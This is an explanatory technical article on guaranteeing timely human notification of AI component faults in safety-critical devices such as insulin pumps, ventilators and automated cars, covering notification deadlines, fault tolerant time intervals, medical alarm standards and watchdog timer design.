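# Guaranteeing timely human notification of AI system faults in safety-critical deployments

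## What has to be guaranteed, and to whom

A device is safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill someone, as with infusion pumps, ventilators and the automated driving systems of cars. Timely fault notification requires that, when part of such a device fails, someone who can act learns of the failure early enough to prevent harm. Engineers have long-established ways of meeting this requirement in conventional devices. Artificial intelligence (AI) components strain those methods because a neural network can produce a dangerous answer while all the hardware and code around it work as designed. AI components are also spreading fast. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI, double the number it had authorised through 2022, according to the Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*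 (Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

### A pump, a child and a parent

Suppose a child with type 1 diabetes sleeps at home wearing an insulin pump. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a small sensor under the skin, sends the pump a reading every five minutes. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules, then sets the next dose. A parent sleeps in another room with a phone by the bed. The parent is the responsible person, meaning the named person who must learn of a fault and can act on it. The child can't fill this role while asleep, and neither can the manufacturer's helpline, because it has nobody at the bedside.

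The case is close to real products. MiniMed (2026) announced FDA clearance of a pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes in people aged seven and older. Neural networks have reached human trials. UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* describes a fifteen-adult trial in which a network kept blood sugar in range for almost as long as an advanced conventional algorithm, with much less computation. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a six-adult pilot of a network small enough for existing pump hardware.

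Too much insulin lowers blood glucose. According to UVA Health's *UVA-Developed Artificial Pancreas Effective for Children Ages 6-13, Study Finds*, severe, unchecked low glucose at night can lead to seizure, coma or death. Too little insulin harms the child more slowly. Glucose rises, and the child may develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition in which the body lacks the insulin to use sugar for energy.

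Suppose that at 02:00 the network begins to set doses several times larger than the child needs. Every time in this table is illustrative.

| Link | What happens | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The network starts setting doses that are far too large | 02:00 |
| Detection | A runtime monitor, a component that checks the network during use, flags the doses | 02:10 |
| Alarm signal | The pump sounds, vibrates and sends a message | 02:10 |
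| Delivery | The message reaches the parent's phone, which rings | 02:11 |
| Perception | The parent wakes and understands what the ringing means | 02:16 |
| Action | The parent has stopped the pump and given the child sugar | 02:25 |

Suppose also that the child could come to harm from 03:00 onwards, and that the parent may need up to 15 minutes to act. The parent then has to know about the fault by 02:45. This is the notification deadline, the latest time at which the responsible person can learn of the fault and still prevent harm. In the table, the parent knows 29 minutes before the deadline.

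One slow link can use up all of that time. A fast phone is no help if the monitor needs an hour of data before it flags anything, and neither is quick detection if the phone holds the message back until 02:50. Even when the notification arrives on time, the child is no safer if the parent silences the alarm and falls asleep again. An overrun of a minute or two will often do no harm, since the other links usually run faster than their worst case. But a guarantee has to hold even when they don't, so every link must keep to its allotted share of the available time.

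Diabetes equipment has failed at every one of these links. The French drug reference Vidal's *Pods OMNIPOD (pompe à insuline externe)* reports a detection failure that led to a recall of wearable pumps, in which a torn tube can leak insulin. The tear only sometimes triggers an alert, so patients may get too little insulin without noticing. The manufacturer knew of 24 serious adverse events worldwide. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the Tandem t:slim X2 pump concerns a failure of the alarm signal, caused by a faulty speaker. Tandem promised software that would detect a failed speaker earlier and add persistent vibration.

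An alert can also fail at the phone. In February 2025 the FDA warned that a badly configured smartphone may not deliver a diabetes alert, or may play it too quietly to notice. People can also sleep through a loud alarm. *CGM alarms*, a page for families from the hospital Children's Health, describes parents who discover that an alarm had been sounding for a while or that their child slept through it.

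The action link can fail even when everything before it has worked. *Riesgo para los diabéticos*, a report in the Spanish newspaper Diario de León, describes a software error in the MiniMed 780G insulin pump. The pump raises an alarm, and if nobody confirms it within 10 minutes, it vibrates and sounds at full volume. Clearing the alarm restarts the pump, but insulin stays off until the user follows further on-screen instructions. A half-awake parent could easily clear the alarm and go back to bed with the insulin still off.

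### Faults, errors, failures and safe states

The standard vocabulary comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In a pump, a damaged memory cell is a fault, the wrong number stored in it is an error, and the delivery of a wrong dose to the child is a failure. Many such errors never cause a failure, because the software overwrites the number before using it.

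Which word applies depends on where one draws the system boundary. A wrong dose calculation is a failure of the neural network, but for the pump as a whole it is an internal error, which a dose limiter might catch. So for an AI component, "fault" needs to cover any defect or condition that can lead the system to behave unsafely, including a wrong output from intact hardware and software.

Detectors can also fail, either by raising a false alarm when no fault is present or by making the opposite mistake, which the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues calls an unsignaled failure. Where there is a notification deadline, a fault counts as missed if no alarm comes before the deadline, even if one comes later. The term "silent failure" has different meanings in different fields. In the 2004 taxonomy, it means that a component delivers nothing. Elsewhere, it means a failure with no sign that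 the device or its user would notice as abnormal, which is the more useful meaning for AI.

A device that detects a fault can sometimes gain time by entering a safe state, a condition it can reach by itself in which the risk is acceptable, at least temporarily. A pump, for example, could stop automatic dosing and return to a fixed schedule. In an FDA recall record, users do this manually by switching off the automatic dosing feature, and the pump then delivers insulin according to their pre-programmed profile.

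The other candidate is to stop. Stopping insulin delivery keeps an overdose from getting larger, but it can't remove insulin already in the body, and it creates the slower danger of having none. Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps Over False Occlusion Alarms* (2026) describes pumps that could report a blockage that did not exist and suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries associated with the problem and no deaths.

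FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) describes an earlier fault in the same product line. The pump's software checks the current through the vibration motor, which alerts the user. When the software wrongly detected a motor fault, insulin delivery stopped and the pump lost contact with both the glucose sensor and the phone app. The notice lists four serious injuries. In the invented household, this malfunction would disconnect the parent's phone from the pump just when the parent needed to be alerted.

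This applies to robots as well as pumps. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, points out that no response is safe in every situation, because a robot that halts while balancing or carrying a load can cause an accident. Whatever safe state a system enters, someone still has to arrive before that state stops being safe.

### Why a neural network's failure modes are opaque

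An engineer can list the ways a valve will fail by looking at its drawing. It can stick open, stick shut, leak or move too slowly. A resistor can break the circuit, short it, or drift in value. Each entry on the list suggests a test and often an alarm. Such lists are never quite complete, even for hardware. Avižienis and colleagues note that engineers typically keep finding design defects in a microprocessor for as long as it is in use. But the list covers most of what goes wrong, and engineers have it before the first device ships.

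Nobody can write that list for a neural network from its design, which is what people mean when they call its failure modes opaque. The network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of learned numbers acting together, and most of them have no identifiable function whose failure could be listed. The typical fault is a bad dose caused by some combination of readings, perhaps unlike anything in the training data, without any part of the network breaking.

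Testing the network in the example on every possible input is impossible. If it uses two hours of readings, it takes in 24 numbers. With 300 possible values for each (an illustrative figure), there are 300^24 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^59.

A network's opacity hides the causes of its faults, but an outside observer can still see whether an answer came, when it came and whether it looked reasonable. These symptoms give a workable way to sort AI faults into five kinds. Some of the medical examples below come from conventional software, because the symptom is the same.

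### Five kinds of AI fault

The simplest case is a component that stops. According to an FDA recall record, a Tandem phone app in 2024 could crash and relaunch repeatedly. The repeated Bluetooth traffic drained the insulin pump's battery, which could shut the pump down early and stop insulin delivery. When an AI component stops, its output stops too, so a watchdog, an independent timer that acts when a component fails to report on time, can detect the failure without any information about insulin.

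A component may also respond too late. A dose that was right for the readings at 02:00 may be wrong by 02:20 because the patient's glucose has changed. *Missed Recall Warnings*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, lists glucose-monitor receivers that fail to pass on alarms or deliver them too late.

Other faults produce output that is obviously implausible, such as a negative dose, or a dose for a small child that would be large for an adult. A report to the FDA alleged that Sonio Detect, AI software for prenatal ultrasound, had labeled the wrong fetal body parts, a mistake that a trained person looking at the image could see. The report did not say that any patient was harmed, and Samsung Medison, the maker, told Reuters that the report did not indicate any safety issue.

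Output that is plausible but wrong is much worse. ItsRecalled, a site that republishes US recall notices, has a notice for Tandem insulin pump software that could miscalculate the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data when the reading at either end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin, and each dose might look like an ordinary response to an ordinary trend.

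The FDA received at least 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's AI heart monitors, which have a learned component, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal event and that no patient was harmed. Even one missed event shows the difficulty, because a monitor that wrongly finds nothing gives the same output as a monitor on a healthy heart.

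The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the device had AI, and has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The system's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. FDA reports can't settle the dispute, because they are often incomplete and do not establish causes. They are also a poor guide to how often faults occur, because people report what they notice and are least likely to notice a wrong answer that looks plausible.

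Finally, accuracy can decline slowly, usually because of drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or in how they relate to the right answer. In the invented household, the child reaches puberty, when the body typically responds less to insulin, and a network trained on younger children does a little worse each month. No single night looks like a fault, so there is no obvious time to file a report. Former FDA staff told Reuters that the agency's scientists used to check whether a device's AI got worse over time; about 15 of the 40 people in their unit were laid off or left in early 2025.

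### Three strengths of promise

When manufacturers promise timely notification, they can mean three different things. Let *T* be the time from the fault until the responsible person knows about it, and *D* the time allowed.

- A fixed bound: for every fault of a named kind, *T* ≤ *D*, as long as the stated assumptions hold.
- A probabilistic bound: for faults of a named kind, under stated conditions, the chance that *T* ≤ *D* is at least some stated figure, such as 99%.
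- Best effort: the device tries to notify someone, with no commitment to a time or to a probability of meeting it.

Small chances of delay can add up across steps. Four steps lie between the fault and the parent learning of it: detection, alarm signal, delivery and perception. If each step overruns its share of the time once in 100 faults, the chance that at least one overruns can be as high as 4 in 100. This upper limit is the sum of the four probabilities, and it holds whether or not the steps fail independently.

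A fixed time bound is only as good as its assumptions. For example, engineers cannot prove that a sleeping parent will wake within five minutes, and a bound that assumes this may be mathematically valid but of little use at night. The robotics survey notes that formal guarantees hold only under their stated assumptions. It adds that human intervention protects poorly when detection comes too late, or when the human lacks the information, time or authority to act.

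The familiar claim that "the device alarms on failure" doesn't amount even to best effort, because nobody can tell what the device is supposed to try to do. The claim leaves out which failures trigger the alarm, so a pump that meets it may alarm on a blocked tube but have no check on the network's doses. It also has no time limit or recipient, so an alarm after three hours would satisfy it, as would a beep under the child's blanket. And it leaves out what has to be true of the phone, the network connection and the parent. Avižienis and colleagues require much the same details in a dependability specification, which must name the classes of faults, the use environment, and the acceptable frequency and severity of failures.

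A usable promise for the invented pump might be that the parent's phone will ring within six minutes if the neural network stops producing doses, where six is again an illustrative number. The promise would apply only if the pump has power, the phone is charged and connected, and its settings let the alarm sound at night. An engineer can test this, and a parent can check the phone before going to bed. Promising that the parent will *know* about the fault would also require an assumption that the ringing wakes them, or a probability that it does. A similar promise about wrong doses would fail whenever the pump could not tell the wrong dose from a right one.

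## Setting the deadline: how long a fault may go unreported

A guarantee of timely notification needs a specific deadline, based on how soon the hazard could cause harm. Engineers work backwards from the moment when harm becomes possible, subtracting the time that each step may take. If no time is left, the design can't depend on a person.

Carmakers call the whole span the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI), a term from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. A steering fault might take a long time to hurt anyone in a car park but less than a second on a motorway. Because the FTTI is a minimum, the motorway sets the limit.

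Factories and chemical plants use a similar quantity called process safety time. It comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In both standards the device must detect the fault and finish reacting before the time runs out:

*detection time + reaction time < time available*

*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts the car standard's scheme. It measures detection time from the fault to its discovery, and reaction time from the discovery until the system is back in a controlled state.

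Both times are worst cases. If a pump runs a self-test every ten minutes, a fault that occurs just after one test stays hidden for almost ten minutes, so the full ten go into the sum. *The Importance of Time*, a guide by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, relaxes this requirement for designs with two channels, because the second channel can still reach the safe state when the first has failed. The guide also quotes a rule from the standard for safety networks that engineers must calculate the worst case and may use measurements only to check that the calculation is plausible. A thousand quick responses on a test bench don't rule out a slow one. For the same reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* rejects average response time as a basis for safety and calls for the slowest responses and the missed deadlines instead.

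Sources also disagree about where the interval ends. In the IEC 61508 definition that Analog Devices quotes, it ends when the protective action has to be complete. In *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, it ends at the hazardous event itself. Suppose that sugar takes 15 minutes to raise the sleeping child's blood glucose and that harm is possible from 60 minutes after the fault. The process safety time is then 45 minutes by the first definition and 60 by the second. A designer who uses the 60 without allowing for the time the sugar takes to work will set the alarm 15 minutes too late.

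### Estimating the interval

ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to identify the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) and divide it among the parts of the system, but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman, 2019). Engineers can easily time the start of the interval by injecting a fault, but to set its end, someone has to decide when a situation has become hazardous.

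Jones, Awowede and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, tackle this for commercial trucks, where many companies supply parts of one vehicle and have trouble agreeing on when a hazard begins. Their method asks the companies to agree on a distance: how far may the truck travel because of the malfunction before the risk is unreasonable? Physics then supplies the time. For example, suppose a fault makes a stationary truck accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The time to cover a distance *s* at acceleration *a* is √(2*s*/*a*), so a tolerance of half a metre gives an FTTI of one second, and a tolerance of two metres gives two seconds. (These figures are illustrative.)

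In a 2024 paper, Jones and colleagues still complained that engineers in the industry record the time of the fault definitively but rely on subjective judgements for the onset of the hazardous event. They propose a trademarked hazard score from 0 to 100, which combines factors such as distance, relative speed, visibility and traffic. Engineers choose a threshold for each combination of malfunction and driving situation, inject the fault, and time how long the score takes to cross the threshold. The shortest time they find becomes the FTTI.

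This makes the measurement repeatable. People still have to judge where to set the threshold, but others can inspect that judgement. The shortest time measured in tests may also not be the shortest on the road, because an untested situation could produce a shorter one.

The child's pump has the same problem. Suppose, again for illustration, that the child's glucose is 134 mg/dL at 02:00, and that the excess insulin starts to act after 20 minutes and then lowers it by 2 mg/dL a minute. Clinicians commonly treat 70 mg/dL as the start of low glucose and 54 as the start of serious low glucose. The child reaches 70 at 02:52, 54 at 03:00 and 40 at 03:07. The 60 minutes to harm in this example is therefore based on harm becoming possible at 54. A cautious paediatrician who used 70 would allow only 52 minutes, and someone who counted only values below 40 would allow 67.

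Part of the interval may also pass before any safety mechanism could detect the fault. In a January 2025 episode of the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast, Ed Marszal, who sits on the committee for the chemical industry's safety standard IEC 61511, describes a reactor whose cooling pump fails. Coolant keeps flowing for a while, then the temperature climbs through its normal range and past the alarm setting. The heat must also warm the metal sleeve around the sensor before the safety system can act, possibly minutes after the process safety time began. Marszal said that the next edition of IEC 61511 would base its response-time requirement on a shorter span, the maximum equipment response time, which starts when the sensor can trigger the safety function. The refining trade journal PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) similarly separates the time to reach the trip point from the time left after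 it.

In the child's case, this lost time is most of the interval. An ordinary low-glucose alarm set at 70 mg/dL could not sound before 02:52, eight minutes before harm is possible, and sugar takes 15 minutes to work once given. A slower fall in glucose would leave more time, but for a fast one the pump has to check the doses themselves, because a glucose alarm would wake someone too late.

### How the medical alarm standard counts delay

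Medical devices have their own standard for alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, which divides the delay at three points in time. The triggering event happens in the patient at *t*₁, the alarm system determines that an alarm condition exists at *t*₂, and the alarm signal starts at *t*₃. Har-El's *Subclause 6.4*, an annotated copy of the standard's own explanation, defines two delays from these:

- The alarm condition delay is *t*₂ − *t*₁, the time the system takes to recognise the event. Filtering out false readings and averaging over several readings both lengthen it.
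- The alarm signal generation delay is *t*₃ − *t*₂, the time from recognition to the signal. It is usually too short to matter clinically, but paging systems and networked devices can stretch it.

The time between intermittent measurements counts towards the alarm condition delay. Suppose an automatic cuff takes a patient's blood pressure every 15 minutes, and the pressure collapses just after a reading. *t*₁ has passed, but the system can't detect the collapse until the next reading, almost 15 minutes later. A nurse who doesn't know about this delay may assume from the silence that the pressure is fine. According to the standard's explanation, not knowing about the delay can lead to incorrect treatment.

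A pause in breathing, by contrast, counts as an event only after it has lasted a set period, so *t*₁ comes at the end of that period and the delay doesn't include the wait. This makes sense for comparing alarm systems, but a safety budget has to include the wait, because the patient is short of oxygen throughout.

For the same reason, an alarm can sound long after a fault begins and still have a short delay under the standard. For a low-glucose alarm on the child's pump, *t*₁ is 02:52, when glucose crosses the limit. If the sensor's next reading came at 02:57 and the alarm sounded at once, the delay would be five minutes, although the fault would have begun 57 minutes earlier.

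The standard's original text (IEC, 2006) requires manufacturers to disclose long delays but sets no maximum for either delay. If the maximum delays add up to more than 10 seconds, the manufacturer must include statistics on how they vary in the instructions for use. If the average delays add up to more than 5 seconds, the instructions must also give those averages, either separately or as a sum. An inspector checks compliance by reading the instructions. A device could therefore take half an hour to raise an alarm and still satisfy this clause, as long as its manual gave the figures. IEC's consolidated edition of 2020 keeps the clause's title, "Disclosure of delays".

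An annotator of Har-El's copy writes in Hebrew that it is wrong to put this responsibility on the user, and proposes a compulsory maximum delay of 10 to 20% of the time needed to begin treatment. If a parent needs 20 minutes to begin treating the child, the limit would be two to four minutes. A sensor that reports every five minutes would exceed that even before counting the time the pump spends checking. The proposal rightly ties the limit to the patient, but the limit should depend on how soon harm could follow rather than how long treatment takes to begin.

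Committees that do want a maximum can draw on IEC TR 60601-4-4 (IEC, 2017), a technical report for people who write the standards for particular kinds of device. It offers model wording for 13 common alarm requirements, including a maximum alarm signal generation delay, with an example for heart monitors. Its contents list has no matching recommendation for the alarm condition delay, which is usually the bigger problem for an AI component because recognising a wrong output takes longer than sounding a buzzer. The model wording is also not binding until a committee adopts it for a particular device.

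### A budget for one night

Every time in the following budget is illustrative, and each is the longest the step may take.

| Step | Minutes | Latest finish |
|---|---|---|
| The next sensor reading arrives | 5 | 02:05 |
| The runtime monitor confirms the fault with one more reading | 5 | 02:10 |
| The alarm reaches the parent's phone | 1 | 02:11 |
| The parent wakes (5), then stops the pump and gives sugar (15) | 20 | 02:31 |
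| The sugar takes effect | 15 | 02:46 |
| Margin | 14 | 03:00 |

The five steps use 46 of the 60 minutes and leave 14. The table also shows that the parent has to know about the fault by 02:30, rather than 02:45 as given earlier. The earlier deadline allowed 15 minutes for the parent to act but did not include the 15 minutes the sugar needs to work.

Suppose parents complain about false alarms, and the manufacturer makes the monitor wait for additional suspicious readings before it raises an alarm. Each extra reading adds five minutes to the delay. Requiring three readings leaves a margin of nine minutes, and requiring four leaves a margin of four minutes. With five, the alarm comes at 02:26 and the sugar takes effect at 03:01, one minute after harm becomes possible. This exceeds the time budget, even though the monitor may now be more accurate than before.

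Designers of other systems make the same tradeoff over much shorter times. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports how fast a robot's perception system detected deliberately introduced faults. It detected a hung AI chip in about 2 milliseconds but took about 2,010 milliseconds to detect a sensor fault. Almost all of the longer delay came from a 2,000-millisecond threshold meant to keep brief noise from triggering the system. Whether two seconds is acceptable depends on how far the robot can move in that time.

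All the steps also share the same margin, so a manufacturer who uses ten of the 14 minutes for extra readings can't also count on those minutes if a parent is slow to wake. Marszal therefore wants each component to have its own time limit. His firm's usual starting point for a chemical plant is 10 seconds in total, with one for the sensor, one for the controller and eight for the valve. The valve's supplier needs to know only the eight-second limit. If a very large valve needs 30 seconds to close, engineers must check that the process allows 32 in total.

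A pump maker can set limits for the sensor, the monitor and the phone app in the same way. The parent's 20 minutes, the largest item in the time budget, must be based on evidence about how people respond to alarms at night.

### When no person can act in time

Human notification can serve as the main protection only if, in the worst case:

*detection + delivery + human response + time for the remedy to work ≤ time to harm*

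If this doesn't hold, the device must enter a safe state by itself, and notification comes second.

Some AI errors cause harm too quickly for a person to respond to an alarm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car that approaches a stopped vehicle while a neural network looks for obstacles in each camera frame. After nine consecutive misses, the car's tracking software loses the stopped vehicle, and after five more, the car crashes. At an illustrative rate of 20 frames a second, those 14 frames last 0.7 seconds. An alarm would give the driver almost no time to act, so the car has to brake on its own.

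*Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) lists a successful transfer of control to the driver as one possible safe state for a partly automated car. The car remains in the hazardous situation until the driver has taken over, so the driver's response time belongs in the sum, as the parent's does.

Notification still matters after an automatic response. If the child's pump automatically stops insulin at 02:10, the child may still need sugar, and if three hours without insulin were acceptable (another illustrative figure), someone would have to restore delivery by 05:10. A pump therefore needs a second time limit in addition to the FTTI, as a car does. The guidelines to the car standard, ISO (2018), pair the FTTI with an "emergency operation tolerant time interval", which, as its name suggests, limits how long a vehicle may keep operating in its emergency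 mode.

Even when a human response passes the test, another control may be better. Har-El's *A.1 General guidance*, from the same annotated alarm standard, ranks the ways to control a risk: safe design first, then protective measures in the equipment, then information such as warnings. Alarms count only as protective measures or information. By that ranking, a pump that could refuse very large doses should do so, even though the parent has 14 minutes to spare.

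The case for waiting for a person is strongest when the safe state can itself cause harm. An automatic response can do harm when the detector is wrong, as when Tandem's false blockage alarms suspended insulin. If a deviation is small and uncertain and there are hours to respond, a pump might do better to wake the parent and leave the insulin running. If the dose is several times too large and there are 60 minutes to respond, the pump should stop the insulin before waking the parent.

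### Devices with no harmless safe state

Switching off a ventilator is hazardous because the patient can't breathe without it. *Envisioning a Safety Island* calls systems without a safe state fail-operational, meaning they must keep working through a fault. According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), cars need this behaviour when switching the system off can't immediately make them safe. A backup then takes over, usually with fewer functions and for a limited time.

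Suppose a home ventilator fails completely, and its patient could suffer lasting injury after four minutes without breathing support (an illustrative figure). If a parent needs five minutes to wake, even an immediate alarm would be too late. In intensive care, a nurse at the bedside might start squeezing a hand-operated breathing bag within one minute, so the same alarm would be soon enough. The time limit therefore depends on both the device and its setting, and a manufacturer that tests only in hospitals has not established it for home use.

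The home ventilator needs a backup that starts within the four minutes, whether or not anyone wakes. The deadline for the alarm then depends on how long the backup lasts. If the backup has a two-hour battery, someone must reach the patient and arrange other support before it runs out. IEC's technical report includes model wording that requires a device to be able to connect to a remote alarm system, and gives the example of a ventilator for a patient who depends on it.

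The switch to the backup must also fit within the interval. In the driving system of *Formal Verification*, the logic that decides which channel is in control must choose correctly within the FTTI. It has to meet the car standard's strictest integrity level, because a wrong choice would make the backup useless. The robot's perception system from the earlier fault tests avoids most of the delay by running two computers at once, so one keeps running during the roughly 40 seconds the other takes to restart after a severe fault.

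Running a neural network on two computers protects against one of them crashing, but much less against a bad decision by the network, because two copies will usually make the same bad decision from the same readings. A ventilator controlled by a network therefore needs a backup that works without the network, such as a fixed breathing rhythm that a doctor has set for the patient. It also needs a way to detect wrong output from the network while the patient can still be helped. If it has no such check, and nobody is close enough to notice, the network shouldn't control that patient's breathing.

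## Detecting an AI component that has stopped, stalled or slowed

AI faults are easiest to detect when a component has stopped or fallen behind, because the detector needs only a clock. It works the same way in a ventilator as in an insulin pump. Engineers usually use a watchdog, a timer that counts down and restarts the computer if it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the count, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. When the software hangs, the kicks stop and the timer runs out.

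Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* describes a failure on the Clementine spacecraft, whose processor had a built-in hardware watchdog that the project left unused over the lead software designer's objections. Clementine had spent two months mapping the Moon when its computer apparently locked up on 7 May 1994 with one or more thrusters firing. The software that limited thruster firing hung too. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes before a hardware reset worked, and by then the craft had almost no fuel left. The software team later wished they had used the watchdog, though they noted that a simple one might not have caught the failure.

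### From a simple timeout to program-flow checking

A simple timeout watchdog fires when the software fails to reset it in time. It detects software that has stopped altogether, but only after the timeout expires. *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014) gives the example of a task that must run every 5 milliseconds but can be 795 milliseconds late before its 800-millisecond watchdog fires. The article recommends a timeout only slightly longer than the period of the slowest task, and short enough that the system stays safe even if any combination of tasks is dead for the full timeout.

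A crashed program may get stuck in a short loop that kicks the watchdog thousands of times a second, so a simple timeout would never fire. A windowed watchdog also sets a minimum time between kicks and treats a kick that comes too early as a failure. For example, if a kick is due every 100 milliseconds, the window might run from 80 to 120. Ganssle reasons that a crashed program will probably speed up or slow down, and is therefore unlikely to kick the watchdog within the window by accident.

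A processor can also signal its watchdog on time while computing wrongly. In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* points out that a windowed watchdog can't confirm that a task is performing the correct operations. A question-and-answer watchdog tests the processor's logic directly. In a chip that Texas Instruments (2020) describes, the watchdog provides a question, and the processor performs a fixed series of arithmetic operations on it to get a four-byte answer. The processor must return the four bytes with the right values, in the right order and within the time window. Texas Instruments' *Is there example code to calculate the answer bytes* advises having the processor calculate the answers instead of looking them up in a table, so that the test covers as much of the processor as possible.

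If the neural network runs on a separate AI chip, a correct answer from the main processor doesn't show that the chip is working. An engineer could test the network in a similar way by running it periodically on a stored set of glucose readings and comparing the dose with the one it gave at the factory. A mismatch would indicate corrupted memory or a failing chip, but the test can't detect mistakes the network was already making when it was new.

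Program-flow checking detects another kind of fault, in which the software skips steps or performs them in the wrong order. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2025), from an alliance of car companies that sets common software standards, calls this checking logical supervision. Programmers place checkpoints in the code and list the permitted moves between them. In the child's pump, the sequence might be to read the glucose, check the reading's age, run the network, apply the dose limit and drive the motor. If corrupted memory makes the program jump from the network straight to the motor, the kicks may still arrive on time and the processor may still answer correctly, but the check detects the fault because that jump isn't on the list.

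The placement of the checkpoints determines how much this check can detect. According to AUTOSAR, a single checkpoint at the start of a cycle can show only when each cycle starts. Checkpoints at every branch can reveal errors inside the cycle, but they make the configuration large and complex.

### Why a timer interrupt must not kick the watchdog

A timer interrupt is a hardware signal that makes the processor pause its work at fixed intervals and run a short routine. *Top Two Mistakes with Watchdog Timers* (2010) describes a watchdog that trips after 250 milliseconds without a reset, and a timer interrupt that resets it every 200. The interrupt can keep running after the main program has hung, so the watchdog may never fire.

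The 2014 article recommends that every task report when it finishes, and that the software reset the watchdog timer only once all have reported. Monitoring the lowest-priority task alone isn't enough, because when a high-priority task stops, the others get more time and the lowest-priority task keeps running. If only the motor task reset the watchdog in the child's pump, the network could stop and the pump might keep repeating its last dose.

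In *Bookout v. Toyota*, his trial slides for a lawsuit over unintended acceleration, the plaintiffs' software expert Barr lists what happened when each of the 24 tasks on the 2005 Camry's engine computer died. The computer kicked its watchdog from a timer interrupt. The watchdog caught one of the 24 deaths. Other protections caught eight, some of them only if the driver moved a pedal, and 15 went undetected in at least one vehicle test. In one test, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph after a task died, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. The fail-safe modes ran inside the same task as the throttle control, so the death of that task could disable both.

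Barr testified for one side and could not identify with certainty which software defect was involved in the crash. Toyota's expert pointed to the system's layers of protection. But the test results matter whatever caused the crash, because they show that the watchdog missed nearly every kind of task death it was meant to detect.

An interrupt can kick the watchdog safely if it can continue only while another program keeps authorising it. In AUTOSAR's design, a supervising program checks the tasks and keeps topping up a counter. A separate driver kicks the hardware on schedule, subtracts one from the counter each time, and stops when the counter reaches zero. As an illustration, if the counter starts at 5, the driver kicks every 20 milliseconds and the hardware timeout is 50 milliseconds, a reset follows about 150 milliseconds after the supervisor stops. That whole time counts towards the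 detection delay. A faulty supervisor that is still running could keep topping up the counter when it shouldn't, so AUTOSAR suggests putting checkpoints inside the supervisor too.

### An independent clock and power supply

Most watchdogs built into a processor share its clock. Ganssle warns that a bad solder joint on the clock crystal can therefore stop both the processor and the watchdog, and that runaway software may reprogram a built-in watchdog. According to Analog Devices' *Comparison of Internal and External Watchdog Timers*, an external watchdog has its own clock, and runaway code can't disable it if it is properly configured.

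Power needs the same separation. If the child's pump has one battery and it fails, the software, the watchdog and the buzzer all stop. A small reserve, such as a capacitor that can run the buzzer for a few minutes, would let the watchdog raise an alarm after the main supply fails. Without a reserve, only another device can detect that the pump has stopped.

### What should happen after the watchdog fires

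Ganssle argues for immediately resetting the processor and everything connected to it when a watchdog fires, because nobody knows what state the electronics are in. Putting a dangerous output in its safe state isn't enough if the crashed software keeps running and can undo it. Ganssle saw this happen with a gauge that measured hot steel using a radioactive source. The watchdog closed the lead shutter, but the crashed code was still running and reopened it while a company vice-president had his head in the beam. A watchdog should therefore lock dangerous outputs in their safe state until the device has restarted and passed its self-tests.

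The restart also takes time, and the device must still reach a safe state within the fault tolerant time interval (Texas Instruments, 2024). An AI component may take longer to restart than other software because it has to reload the network and recover its recent inputs. If the pump's network uses two hours of readings and the restart erases them, the pump may not be able to calculate a dose reliably until it has collected more. The pump should store the readings where a reset can't erase them, or return to a fixed insulin schedule in the meantime.

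Automatic restarts can hide a fault. Ganssle describes a product whose users complained of slow responses. It was crashing and resetting up to several thousand times a second, with no other outward sign. A neural network that crashes on a particular pattern of readings will probably crash again if it receives the same pattern after a restart. The child's pump could restart once on its own and record the event, then switch to the fixed schedule and wake the parent if the watchdog fires again within an hour. The 2014 article treats every watchdog reset during testing as a failure that must be investigated, which is the right rule for a medical device even when the restart works.

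The reaction should also match the fault. AUTOSAR's options range from telling the affected component to recover, to shutting down one part of the software, to resetting the whole computer. In the Tandem Mobi, by contrast, the reaction to a false vibration-motor fault (Malfunction 12 in FDA's notice) disabled the whole pump, including the separate mechanism that delivers insulin.

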